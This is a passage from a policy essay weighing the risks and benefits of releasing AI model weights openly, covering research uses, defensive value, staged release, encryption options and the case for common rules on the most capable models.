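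Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with hosted ones, citing *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and others, 2024). They expect that some models could be dangerous if released openly, and that keeping others closed could hold back science or concentrate power.

### What openness is good for

*Deep Ignorance* reports research that would be hard to do with hosted models. O'Brien and colleagues needed to control their models' training data and alter their parameters, and they published the models so that others could continue the work. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model similarly let outside safety researchers study a system close to the leading ones without asking its developer for permission.

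The evidence of wider economic benefits is indirect. Özcan and colleagues cite a study's estimate that open-source software will contribute about 2.2% to national economies in the long run, but they admit that there are few studies of advanced open-weight models. These models differ from ordinary open-source software because developers often publish the weights without the training data or the full code.

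Open weights can also help defenders. The organizations in Project Glasswing lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks because of a dispute they had no part in. Nobody can take an open-weight model away from a hospital's security team, and the team can examine its own network without sending confidential data to another company. Attackers can keep the model too. Whether attackers or defenders gain more probably depends on how quickly defenders can act on what they learn. A software company can sometimes repair a flaw within days of finding it, while developing a vaccine and producing enough of it takes much longer.

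These benefits don't all require the most capable models. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded open-weight text models were about 400 times as large as others. A strict rule for the largest models could exempt most of the others.

### Releasing a model in stages

A developer can release a model in stages. It can first give the model to a small group of testers, then offer it as a hosted service, then let customers fine-tune it on the developer's computers, and publish the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Until it publishes the weights, the developer can still see how people use the model and change its plans.

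The stages are useful only if the developer looks for the right problems. Stability AI gave testers early access to Stable Diffusion but did not report asking them to check whether the model could make sexual deepfakes. A period of hosted access would probably have revealed that misuse quickly, because so many people attempt it. It would reveal less about catastrophic misuse, because someone planning an attack has good reason to avoid a monitored service and wait for the weights.

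Casper and colleagues also discuss options between fully open and fully closed release. A developer could keep part of the model on its own server, tie the model to particular hardware, or encrypt it so that people can run it only with the developer's cooperation. None of these is ready for wide use. Current encryption methods, for instance, can handle models with tens of millions of parameters, while large language models have billions. Staged release also costs money, and Kamachee and colleagues note that it may burden academics and small developers more than large companies.

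Özcan and colleagues propose that developers should need better evidence that the risks are under control before they openly release more capable models. The main difficulty is that one company can publish what another has withheld. If ten developers each have a model with the same dangerous ability, and each has a 90% chance of correctly deciding not to release it, there is still a 65% chance that at least one will. Careful developers can't prevent this alone, which is an argument for common rules on the most capable models.

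Developers that withhold their models' weights can still give defenders time to prepare. Bengio and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading hosted ones, and that the gap had been shrinking. When a hosted model first shows a dangerous ability, defenders can expect an open-weight model to have it some months later. Software companies could use the hosted model during those months to find and repair flaws. Governments could require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders, if they can pass a law that fast. Defenders can start only once the hosted model's developer discloses what it has found, and they will have less time if the next company to reach the same ability publishes its weights.
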